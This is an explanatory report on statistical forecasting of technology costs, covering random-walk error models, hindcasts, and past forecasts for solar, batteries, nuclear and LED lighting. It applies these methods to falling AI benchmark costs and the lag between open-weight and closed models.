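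Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, with μ = ω*r*. For solar modules, ω*r* is −0.380 × 0.318 = −0.121, and Lafond and colleagues also got −0.121 by measuring the drift directly. The forecasts differ when production speeds up or slows down. A government-funded building programme should lower the price under Wright's law but not under Moore's. That argument for subsidy assumes that production causes the cost to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and low prices also raise production by leading people to buy more.

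### The forecast and its error

One way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treat every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Suppose a shortage raises the price one year. On the straight-line model, the price should return to the old line. On the random walk, next year's fall starts from the new, higher price, so shocks accumulate.

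The forecast log price τ years ahead is today's log price plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change in log price over the last *m* years. That average depends only on the first and last prices. Suppose a sensor cost $100, $74, $67, $52, $50 and $37 in six successive years. Its price fell to 37% of the starting price in five years, so the forecast for five years from now is 37% of $37, or about $13.70. The yearly changes in log price were about −0.30, −0.10, −0.25, −0.04 and −0.30, with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation, K, of 0.12.

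The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and τ of them, each with variance K², add up to a variance of τK². The estimated drift may also be wrong. It is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together these give

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error therefore grows with the horizon, and a longer record reduces only the second term, which comes from not knowing the drift. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and the second is larger at longer horizons.

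For the sensor, τ and *m* are both 5, so the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10 and the standard error is 0.12 × √10 = 0.38. The forecaster also estimated K, from only five changes, so the error follows Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. The 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the forecast, or a factor of 2.9 up or down. The sensor will probably cost between $4.70 and $40, a range that includes prices slightly higher than today's. If the forecaster had estimated the same drift and volatility from twenty years of prices, the range would be about $7 to $26.

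### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They tested the method with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years that use only earlier data. For every technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast each later year, up to twenty years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool errors across technologies as different as beer and transistors.

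The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of a year of fast progress to follow another. A run of good years then looks like a strong trend, and a forecaster with a short record extends it too far. They replaced n(t) with v(t) + θv(t − 1), so that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. At long horizons with long records, this multiplies the expected squared error by roughly

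(1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the factor is 1.9 and the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly all horizons. The errors also follow the predicted Student distribution closely enough to pass a statistical test that a model with θ = 0.25 fails. For the sensor, the correction widens the five-year range to about $3.50 to $54, though the formula is only approximate with so few data points.

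Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the size of the errors, so the fit in size is expected. The better evidence is that this one value works across twenty horizons and also gives the right distribution of errors. When they estimated θ for each technology separately, the average was only about 0.25, so the higher value may be making up for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. They also suspect that using a single θ for all technologies is wrong.

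Their results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could expect, because they chose which technologies counted as improving by looking at the whole record, including the years used to test the forecasts. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year over the twenty years in their data. A forecaster partway through such a record can't know whether a technology belongs with the 53 that were kept or the 13 that were dropped. Even among the 53, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

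Two of their findings help set the margin for a new technology. Forecast errors fell steadily as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, so a forecaster should normally use all the data available. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. DNA sequencing had both the fastest drift in the set, −0.84, and the highest volatility, 0.83.

### The chance that one technology undercuts another

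Farmer and Lafond extend the method to two technologies. Let S be the one that is improving and C its competitor, and let Z be the logarithm of C's cost minus the logarithm of S's. S is cheaper whenever Z is above zero. If both costs follow the random walk and move independently, Z has a normal distribution τ years from now, with

mean = (today's gap) + τ × (μ_C − μ_S)

variance = B × (K_S² + K_C²)

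B is the bracketed term τ + τ²/m from the error formula, increased to account for autocorrelation. The probability that S is cheaper is the share of that distribution above zero. This equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the distribution's mean divided by its standard deviation.

Their example starts in 2013 with solar modules at three times the cost of an imaginary competitor whose cost stays flat on average. Solar has a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so solar closes the gap in about eleven years, in 2024, when the probability reaches 50%. The competitor's volatility does not move that date, but it does change how fast the probability rises around it. Their formula gives these values:

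| Year | Solar cheaper, if the competitor's cost never varies | Solar cheaper, if the competitor is as volatile as solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2033 | 78% | 71% |
| 2045 | 90% | 82% |

With a steady competitor, the probability takes six years to rise from 10% to 50% and another 21 to reach 90%. The late side of the range is longer because the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. A forecaster who published only "2024" would leave out this 27-year range, which remains even with 33 years of data.

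Suppose a rival to the invented sensor costs a steady $20. The sensor's forecast price reaches $20 in about three years. The probability that the sensor is cheaper than its rival after five years is about 76% with the autocorrelation correction and 81% without it.

The formula gives the probability that S is cheaper in a particular year. The probability that S has been cheaper at some time by then is higher, because in a random walk S can become cheaper and then lose that advantage. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts tested forecasts of the costs of single technologies, not of the dates when one became cheaper than another.

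It is reasonable to assume that price shocks are independent for solar panels and coal, but not for open-weight and closed AI models, which run on similar chips. If cheaper chips lower both models' prices together, much of the volatility in the gap between them cancels. With equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.8 between the shocks, the variance of the gap is a fifth of what the independent formula gives, and the standard deviation is less than half. The gap would then be easier to forecast than either price. But if both prices also fall at the same rate, the expected gap never closes, and the probability that the more expensive model becomes the cheaper one stays below 50% at every horizon.

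### Experience curves and experts

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcast with Wright's law on 51 of the technologies. They used the cumulative production that actually occurred, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. An earlier study they cite had found experience curves vastly better than a time trend.

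Wright's law gained so little because a running total changes smoothly even when yearly output does not. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g ÷ 2)

where *g* is the average growth rate of production. If production grows by 10% a year, the total is only about 22% as volatile as yearly output. Cumulative production then rises almost as steadily as the calendar, so it adds little information that the date didn't already give. For a forecast in which growth carries on as before, Lafond and colleagues judge Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate. They recommend Wright's law when production is itself a decision, as it is for a government.

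The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared both kinds of forecast with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies for which they had suitable data. The model forecasts used Wright's and Moore's laws and started from various earlier years. Their middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts were nonetheless more confident about 2030, generally giving narrower ranges than the models.

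Both groups underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts had tended to overestimate it. The difference may come from the samples. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers one particular period and energy technologies whose costs are correlated. Six related technologies that all did well by 2019 amount to little more than one piece of evidence, which doesn't justify adding a standard correction for pessimism to every forecast.

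Where no long price record exists, experts can still be useful if they judge a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then converted the answers into rates of cost decline seen in comparable technologies. When they checked the method against past costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrating solar plants, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%.

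### The price of a benchmark score

The closest AI equivalent to the cost of a solar module is the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The decline was slowest on games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

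In Farmer and Lafond's terms, a 13-fold yearly fall in price is a drift of −2.56, three times that of DNA sequencing. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year for a given level of benchmark performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall.

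Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option at each moment and count the cost of answering a question. Zhu instead counted the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, and used a hedonic index, which estimates from all posted prices how much the price changes for a model of constant capability. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year in that period, and nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Even the cheapest token price among the more capable models fell by no more than about 57% a year.

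Zhu's token prices leave out savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears should therefore start from the faster estimates, while a buyer who stays with one model should expect its price to change little.

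Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Six of the ten that anchor the scale showed signs consistent with contamination. When Zhu left them out, the ranking of models barely changed, but one version of the estimate dropped from 59% a year to 32%, because the distances between models changed and a price index uses those distances. Two forecasters can therefore agree on which model is better and still disagree about how fast capability is getting cheaper.

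### What three years of data can support

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold figure, dates the trend from 2023. That gives three yearly changes, but Farmer and Lafond's test requires at least four, because with three the Student distribution has infinite variance. Quarterly prices would provide twelve changes and a better estimate of volatility, but the drift would be no more certain, because it would still depend on the first price, the last price and the three years between them.

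If AI costs are as volatile as DNA sequencing costs (K = 0.83) and the 13-fold annual decline continues, a task that costs $1 today would cost 0.6 cents in two years, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 11.5 cents. With thirty years of data, the range would be 0.06 to 6.4 cents. The short record accounts for 40% of the variance at two years and more than 60% at five. Both ranges are too narrow because they treat K as known and leave out autocorrelation. AI costs may also be more volatile than sequencing costs, since they are falling three times as fast and the pattern among the 53 technologies suggests that faster improvement comes with more volatility.

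The formula also assumes a constant drift, but Roodman and Bye found that the drift slows as a performance level ages. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it falls by 66% a quarter. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. A forecaster who applied the 13-fold average to a two-year-old level would predict a cost one year later that is about a third of the real one. The decline also varied over calendar time. Half of the decline Zhu measured came in two months of 2025, when several cheap models entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

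Some of the fall in price may come from subsidies rather than better technology. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss. If the subsidies ended, prices could rise even while the underlying cost kept falling, and a forecaster could not predict this from past prices alone.

At the early rate of decline, 66% a quarter, the price of a newly reached score falls to about a ninth of its starting level in six months. Six months is within the range of lags that researchers have measured between closed and open-weight models. A closed model's launch price is therefore likely to be out of date by the time an open-weight model matches it, so a forecast of when open-weight models will be cheaper should use the lowest price expected on that day.

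## How price forecasts for solar, batteries, nuclear and LED lamps turned out

Farmer and Lafond's error formula is for forecasts made only by extending a past price trend. Most of the energy and lighting forecasts that governments and companies relied on came from other methods, such as models of the whole energy system, industry roadmaps and analysts' judgement. Some of these forecasts were too high and others too low, and the largest errors were close to a factor of four.

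### Solar costs against the models

Governments plan climate policy using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, checked 2,905 projections from these models of how fast the cost of building a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

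Differences in the yearly rate of cost decline compound. A solar system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, $54 at 6% a year and $20 at the actual rate. The average projection for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost. If a competing technology's cost had stayed at $50, solar would have matched it in 2036 at the average projected rate and in 2014 at the actual rate.

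The figure of 2,905 overstates how many forecasters were wrong, because research teams ran the same models many times under different assumptions about policy. The teams also had an advantage over true forecasters, because they started these projections from 2010 but reported them in 2014, when part of the fall had already happened.

Extending the trend would have given a better forecast, though still not an accurate one. Solar costs had fallen by roughly 10% a year for several decades. In the example above, that rate implies a cost of $35 in 2020, when the actual cost was $20. With the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for solar modules and thirty years of data, their formula gives a 95% range of about $7 to $160. The actual cost is well inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include a rise in cost, so this is a weak test of the method. Way and colleagues, some of whom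 developed the method, write that forecasts based on trends consistently did much better than the models.

### Floors, caps and old data

Way and colleagues blame part of the models' error on cost floors, which are levels below which modellers assume a technology's cost can never fall. The model follows an experience curve or a yearly rate of decline until it reaches the floor, then holds the cost constant. A floor is plausible because a solar plant will always need some glass, steel and labour, but modellers have to guess its level, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors they published between 1997 and 2020. Way and colleagues know of no good evidence for such floors and leave them out of their own forecasts.

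An assumed cost floor can cause a larger error in a forecast crossover date than in a forecast price. Suppose a technology costs $100, its rival costs $30, and the modeller sets a floor of $40. The model then predicts that the technology will never reach parity, however fast its cost declines. If the true cost falls by 15% a year, the technology reaches parity in a little over seven years.

Modellers also capped how fast solar could grow or how large a share of the energy supply it could take, although solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. In a model that uses Wright's law, a cap on growth also slows the fall in cost. Halving the growth rate of module production, for example, cuts the ten-year fall in price from about 70% to 45%. Many models then select technologies by cost, so a high projected cost for solar reduces how much is built in the model, which keeps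 the projected cost high. Way and colleagues warn that small forecasting errors can grow quickly in this loop.

Newer cost forecasts have improved but still tend to be too high. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas et al., 2025) compared more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies, all published since 2020, with market data on solar, wind and batteries. Most projected costs for 2050 were about the same as costs builders had already achieved. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected investment cost for 2050 was 30% higher than the current one. One study projected that solar plants in Egypt would cost about $1,600 per kilowatt in 2025, whereas the least optimistic of the average projections for 2030 was $1,050.

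Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues attribute the wide spread of investment costs to outdated data, different learning rates and regional "soft costs" such as permits and labour. If prices fall by 15% a year, a forecaster who starts from a three-year-old price begins 63% too high and carries that error into every later year. Many of the studies also chose discount rates arbitrarily, although levelised costs are very sensitive to them.

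The evidence on onshore wind is less clear. Current projects cost between $770 and $2,100 per kilowatt, and the studies' projections for 2030, $940 to $1,660, fall within that range. The reviewers use the phrase "overly pessimistic" only for projections of large solar plants and batteries.

A projection for 2050 can't be proven wrong yet, and it would be right if solar costs stopped falling now and stayed flat for 25 years. After decades of steep decline, a forecaster needs a specific reason to assume this, but the reviewers found that in most studies the decline simply faded after 2030.

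### Dated forecasts of solar parity

Some forecasts of when solar would reach price parity have been too early and others too late. The International Energy Agency's 2010 solar roadmap projected that large plants would generate electricity for 7 to 13 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2030, cheap enough to compete at wholesale prices in some regions. By 2020 the global average for new large plants was just under 6 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, already below the range projected for 2030.

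The US Department of Energy was closer. In 2011 it set a target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large solar plants by 2020, the price at which it judged solar could compete without subsidy. In 2017 it announced that the industry had reached the target. This was a target rather than a forecast, and the department was also funding research to meet it.

Deutsche Bank's analysts erred the other way. In October 2014 they forecast that solar would cost no more than the average retail price of electricity in 47 US states in 2016 if the government kept its 30% tax credit. Congress extended the credit, but in early 2016 the firm GTM Research counted only 20 states where household solar had reached parity. Part of the shortfall comes from GTM Research's definition of parity, which compared the cost of solar with the savings on the first year's bill instead of with the average price. Household systems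 also have higher costs for sales, permits and labour, which fall more slowly than the price of panels.

Costs for large plants fell sooner than the long-range forecasts predicted, while costs for household systems fell later than the two-year forecast predicted. A forecaster who had studied only one of these markets would have corrected forecasts for the other in the wrong direction.

### Batteries and the $100 threshold

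Early battery forecasts were also too pessimistic. In 2015, Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson reviewed published cost estimates for electric-car batteries and found that the leading manufacturers were paying about $300 per kilowatt-hour, much less than earlier studies had reported. Later forecasters had better data but were too optimistic.

Car analysts treated $100 per kilowatt-hour as the battery price at which an electric car would cost about as much to buy as a petrol car. In December 2019 BloombergNEF, an energy research company, put the average price of a battery pack at $156 per kilowatt-hour and forecast that it would be close to $100 by 2023. Way and colleagues found that lithium-ion costs fell by 12% a year from 1995 to 2018. At that rate, the price would fall from $156 to $100 by mid-2023, nearly the same date as BloombergNEF's forecast.

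In 2023 the average was $139. Prices had risen in 2022, when battery materials became scarce, and then resumed falling from a higher level, as they would in a random walk. BloombergNEF's averages were $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, so prices were still above the threshold two years after the forecast date.

The forecast was wrong by one year or more, depending on which batteries count. Packs for fully electric cars averaged $97 in 2024, so they crossed the threshold one year late. The average across all uses and regions was still above it at the end of 2025. Location matters even more. Packs in China averaged $84 in 2025, while packs cost 44% more in North America (about $121) and 56% more in Europe (about $131).

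Forecasts of price parity for cars also turned out differently by region. In 2017 BloombergNEF expected unsubsidised electric cars to start matching petrol cars on purchase price from 2025, and most types of car to do so by 2029. In China parity came early. According to the International Energy Agency, about two thirds of the electric cars sold there in 2024 cost less than comparable conventional cars, even without incentives. In Germany the average battery-electric car still cost about 20% more than a conventional one that year, and in the United States about 30% more. No single worldwide date could have been right for all three countries, and a crossover date for AI models has the same problem if buyers in some countries can't use the cheapest open-weight models.

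### Nuclear power

Forecasters underestimated nuclear costs, the opposite of the solar modellers' mistake, and did so for longer. A 2008 US Congressional Budget Office study compared the estimated and final costs of 75 nuclear reactors whose construction began between 1966 and 1977. Utilities' estimates at the start of construction averaged about $940 per kilowatt in 2006 dollars, before financing. The final costs averaged about $2,960, a little over three times as much.

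Utilities continued to underestimate the cost of nuclear reactors after the early overruns. For reactors begun in 1966 and 1967, they expected to pay about $610 per kilowatt and paid about $1,280. For those begun in 1974 and 1975, they expected about $1,260, roughly what the earlier plants had cost, and paid about $4,800. Large reactors took many years to build, so utilities had to commit to the next plant before they knew the final cost of the last one, and regulators tightened safety requirements in the meantime.

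More recent projects repeated the pattern. Georgia's two new Vogtle reactors were expected to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion.

Nuclear costs stayed flat or rose, even though Way and colleagues note that nuclear power in the 1970s was growing about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown in recent decades. Wright's law links growing production to falling cost, so a forecaster at the time seemed to have good reason to expect cheaper nuclear power. Growth in production is a reason to expect lower costs only if the technology has already become cheaper as production grew.

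### LED lamps and their tipping points

LED lighting has the most detailed record, because the US Department of Energy paid for a series of price forecasts and analysts then collected actual prices from shops' websites. The prices are per kilolumen (1,000 lumens of light). A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2012) used an industry roadmap that ran to 2020 and extended it to 2030. It forecast that the price of an LED lamp would fall from $55 per kilolumen in 2010 to $11.25 in 2015, $6.28 in 2020 and $3.34 in 2030, and then level off at about $3. It assumed the same rate of decline for luminaires (complete light fittings), from $181 in 2010 to a plateau of about $13.

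The near-term part of this forecast was too optimistic. According to *Light-emitting diode lighting products* (Gerke, 2020), typical household LED bulbs cost $16 per kilolumen in 2015, 42% above the forecast. In 2017 they cost $12, compared with about $9 on the forecast path. General inflation explains only part of these gaps. The forecast did worse on luminaires. Its path for 2017 was at about $33, and eleven of the twelve kinds of luminaire whose prices the department later published cost more.

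The long-term part of the forecast was too pessimistic. Gerke mentions anecdotal reports that some household bulbs were selling for less than $3 by about 2020, ten years before the forecast date and below the assumed price floor. Gerke says that subsidies, or manufacturers cutting quality, may explain these prices. If the reports are representative, the assumption of a price floor was wrong for lighting, as it had been for solar power.

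In April 2012, a group of North American electric utilities asked for a roadmap forecasting when each kind of LED product would reach its "tipping point" and become cost-effective. They wanted to look two to three years ahead to decide which products to subsidise and by how much. *SSL Pricing and Efficacy Trend Analysis for Utility Program Planning* (Tuenge, 2013), written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, was the first step toward that roadmap. It fitted curves to the prices of lamps that the government had bought for testing and of streetlights that the city of Seattle had ordered in bulk. Several kinds of lamp had become cheaper at about the same rate, so one curve could cover all lamps and another all luminaires. The curves implied that prices would fall by about 55% for lamps and 30% for luminaires from late 2013 to 2017.

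Tuenge used directional lamps (spotlights and floodlights) as an example. In September 2013 Tuenge collected 192 prices from six retail chains and averaged the prices of each brand's cheapest model. LED lamps wider than three inches cost $30 per kilolumen and smaller ones cost $50. Applying the lamp curve gave forecasts of $13 and $22 for the start of 2017. Tuenge expected the larger lamps to match the price of compact fluorescent floodlights at about $13, and the smaller ones to match halogen spotlights at about $22.

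Prices fell more slowly. Yamada, Penning and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Savings Forecast of Solid-State Lighting in General Illumination Applications*, collected prices from 17 online sellers and found that in 2017 large directional lamps cost $19 to $20 per kilolumen and small ones $35, roughly 50% and 60% above Tuenge's projections. The comparison exaggerates Tuenge's error, because Tuenge tracked the cheapest model from each brand, while Yamada and colleagues estimated a typical price.

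Typical prices are also clearer evidence that Tuenge's price curve was too steep. The typical large lamp already cost $21 in 2015 and was barely cheaper two years later, though Tuenge had projected a fall of more than a third over that period. In 2019 Yamada and colleagues forecast that it would not reach $13 until 2030. If a large directional lamp matches its rival at $13, the tipping point on typical prices had moved from 2017 to 2030. An error of about half in the price became an error of thirteen years in the date because prices had levelled off just above the threshold.

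The projection for ordinary bulbs seems to have been much more accurate. *The evolving price of household LED lamps* (Gerke, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) fits a price curve that puts a 60-watt equivalent at about $19 in the autumn of 2013, or $24 per kilolumen. Yamada and colleagues report $12 per kilolumen for 2017, a fall of 50% compared with the projected 55%. This is only a rough check, because the two teams sampled different shops and summarised prices differently. The luminaire projection is harder to test, because Tuenge converted the projected percentage falls into dollar prices only for directional lamps.

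Exponential curves fitted the price data as well as the curves Tuenge used, but gave even lower prices for 2017. Tuenge's method was therefore the more cautious one, and it still overestimated how far prices would fall. Tuenge also did not project the prices of competing bulbs, so the report's tipping points assume that those prices stay constant. That assumption suits halogen lamps better than a competing technology that is also improving.

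The fall in LED lamp prices slowed as the light-emitting chips became a smaller share of the cost. A lamp also contains electronics, a heat sink and a housing, but in the early years the chips made up most of the cost and became cheaper very quickly. By 2016 they accounted for less than a fifth of manufacturing cost, according to Gerke, so even free chips would have reduced it by less than that. Tuenge had already suggested this explanation for the slower fall in the price of luminaires, whose housings and lenses make up more of the price. A price trend measured while the fastest-falling component makes up most of the cost will tend to overstate how quickly prices fall once the other components do.

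Gerke and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded LED bulb prices from five online retailers, usually every week, from late 2011 to mid-2014. Prices fell by 25% to 36% a year (28% to 44% as a continuous rate), fastest for the brightest bulbs. The Department of Energy had forecast that prices would fall by another factor of three by 2030. At the measured rates, that would take two and a half to four years.

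The government's forecast was closer than the Gerke trend for 2017, although the finding had seemed to show that the forecast was far too slow. Had the trend for 60-watt equivalents continued, they would have cost about $6 per kilolumen in mid-2017. The department's 2012 path implied about $9, and the typical price was $12. By the start of 2020 the trend implies about $2.60, in line with the anecdotal prices below $3. Gerke and colleagues had tracked a price near the cheap end of the market because their survey showed that about 80% of buyers paid that much or less. Their trend may have described the cheapest bulbs well but been too low for typical ones.

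Part of the early fall also came from a change in the products on sale. Gerke and colleagues first estimated that each doubling of cumulative sales cut the price by 20% to 26%, compared with 14% to 15% for older kinds of bulb. A year later, after they repeated the analysis and accounted for brand, brightness and other features, their estimate fell to 18%. Cheaper brands had been entering the market, so the average price fell faster than the price of a bulb of constant quality. Estimates also depend on the market studied. Semiconductor Today's *LED lamp retail pricing falls 19.2% year-on-year in September* (2014) gives a slower rate for the average lamp across 15 countries, equivalent to a fall of about 21% per unit of light.

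In 2016 the Department of Energy published two forecasts for household LED bulbs. Manufacturers, asked about each component, expected the cost of making a bulb to fall by 40% between 2015 and 2020. Analysts who extended the price trend expected the price to fall by 75%, from $16 to $4 per kilolumen. If Gerke's anecdotal prices are right, the cheapest bulbs fell in price even more than the analysts expected.

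Gerke offers two reasons why the manufacturers' figure was lower. First, manufacturers priced the components of current designs, but later designs needed fewer parts. More efficient chips, for example, give off less heat and can use a smaller heat sink. Second, manufacturers can keep prices high while their costs fall, until competition forces prices down faster than costs. An accurate cost forecast can therefore lead to a wrong price forecast. The cost of running an AI model and the price its developer charges could diverge in the same way.

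### The size and direction of the errors

In the table, an error above 1 means the technology turned out more expensive than forecast. For forecasts of dates, the last column gives the error in years.

| Forecast | Horizon | Forecast value | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast, or error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system cost in 2020 (2010 = $100), average of 2,905 model projections | 10 years | $77 | $20 | 0.26 |
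| Large solar plants at 7 cents or less per kilowatt-hour, International Energy Agency | 20 years | 2030 at the earliest | By 2020 | At least 10 years too late |
| US states at solar retail parity in 2016, Deutsche Bank | 2 years | 47 | 20 | Too early for 27 states, partly by definition |
| Average battery pack price in 2023, BloombergNEF | 4 years | About $100 | $139 | 1.4 |
| US reactors begun 1966–77, cost per kilowatt | Construction period | $940 | $2,960 | 3.1 |
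| LED lamp price in 2015, U.S. Department of Energy | 3 years | $11.25 | $16 | 1.4 |
| LED lamp price of $3.34, U.S. Department of Energy | 18 years | 2030 | About 2020 (anecdotal) | About 10 years too late |
| Large directional LED lamps in 2017, Tuenge | 3 years | $13 | $19–20 | 1.5 (different price measures) |
| Small directional LED lamps in 2017, Tuenge | 3 years | $22 | $35 | 1.6 (different price measures) |

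The price forecasts for two to four years ahead were all too optimistic, by 40% to 60%. The long-range forecasts for solar and LEDs were too pessimistic by much more. Reactor estimates also looked many years ahead but were too low by a factor of three, so the forecast horizon alone can't explain the errors. Solar and LED forecasters assumed that costs would fall more slowly or reach a floor, while utilities expected each new reactor to avoid the cost overruns of the last. The short-range errors had more ordinary causes, such as a materials shortage for batteries and a fading trend for lamps.

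A single multiplier can't safely correct these errors, because a forecaster who had learned from solar to assume faster progress would have made the battery forecast worse. Over a few years, an allowance of 50% either side would have covered most of these outcomes. It still wouldn't pin down the date very well, since that also depends on how steeply the curve is falling as it nears the threshold.

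### Whether famous successes bias the sample

Solar panels, batteries and LEDs are well documented largely because they became cheap, which gave analysts a reason to keep their price records and reviewers a reason to check the forecasts. Technologies that never became cheap seldom get this attention. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same today as they did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon from fossil-fuel plants has shown no promising fall in cost in fifty years. Someone who knew only the solar, battery and LED records would conclude that new technologies usually become cheap and that forecasters usually fail to predict it.

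The bias is also a reason to judge the solar models less harshly. If five of twenty new technologies will fall in cost by 10% a year and the other fifteen won't fall, the average decline is 2.5% a year. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and predicts 2.5% for each will be right on average but will badly underestimate the decline for all five successes. Reviewers who study only those five will conclude that the forecaster was always too pessimistic. The solar models' average forecast of 2.6% a year would have been sensible for a technology with no cost history.

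By 2010, however, solar had been on sale for half a century and its price had fallen by about 10% a year for decades. The modellers were wrong to ignore this record in their forecasts. Way and colleagues find that once a technology has an established rate of improvement, the rate tends to persist and breaks are rare. This finding also has a selection problem, because a rate counts as established only if it has already lasted. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies were selected in a similar way.

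Nuclear power is the only failure among these four cases, which are too few to estimate how often a promising technology disappoints. It is still a warning about which evidence to trust, because reactor builders had fast growth, strong government support and confident estimates, but no record of falling costs. The price of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen steeply, so it resembles solar in 2010 more than reactors in 1970. But that record covers only about three years, about as long as the LED data that gave a trend twice as fast as the one typical prices later followed.

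The comparison is also too favorable to open-weight models in one respect, because solar and LEDs were catching up with rivals whose costs hardly changed, whereas closed AI models become cheaper and more capable every few months. The historical record can suggest how far off a forecast of one price might be, but it contains few tests of forecasts in which both technologies improve equally fast.

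## Projecting when two rising capability curves meet

The date when two curves meet depends on the gap between them and how fast it closes. When both rise at nearly the same speed, a small error in either slope can move the date by years.

### The gap divided by the difference in slopes

If both curves are straight lines, they meet after

time to crossing = present gap ÷ (trailing curve's rate of improvement − leading curve's rate of improvement)

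If a price falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls in a straight line. Suppose a technology costs twice as much as its rival, whose price stays flat. The gap between the logarithms of their prices is ln 2, or 0.693. If the technology's price falls by 10% a year, its logarithm falls by 0.105 a year, and the prices meet after 0.693 ÷ 0.105 = 6.6 years.

For AI models, it is easier to work with the lag. If open-weight models are three months behind and the lag shrinks by 0.1 months every month, it reaches zero after 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 months. The table shows both examples at different rates.

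| Yearly fall in price, against a flat rival at half the price | Time until the prices meet | Monthly fall in a 3-month lag | Time until the scores meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.4 years | 0.2 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.1 months | 30 months |
| 8% | 8.3 years | 0 | Never |

A forecaster who can't decide between 8% and 12% can still tell a buyer to expect parity in five to nine years, but one who can't decide between 0 and 0.2 can't say whether open-weight models will ever catch up.

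Small differences in growth rates determine whether the lag closes and how long that takes. If closed models gain *a* points a month on some index and open-weight models gain *b*, the lag shrinks by (*b* − *a*) ÷ *a* months per month. If closed models gain 2 points a month, a three-month lag is a gap of 6 points. Open-weight models close it in 15 months if they gain 2.4 points a month, in 30 months if they gain 2.2, and never if they gain 2.0.

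Measuring such a small difference takes a long record. Suppose a forecaster measures the lag twice, a year apart, with a standard error of one month each time. The change in the lag then has a standard error of 1.4 months, or 0.12 months per month, which is larger than the 0.1 the forecaster hopes to detect. Measurements three years apart would reduce the error to 0.04 if the rate held steady throughout. A standard error of one month is also optimistic, since published lags for the same month differ by more than that.

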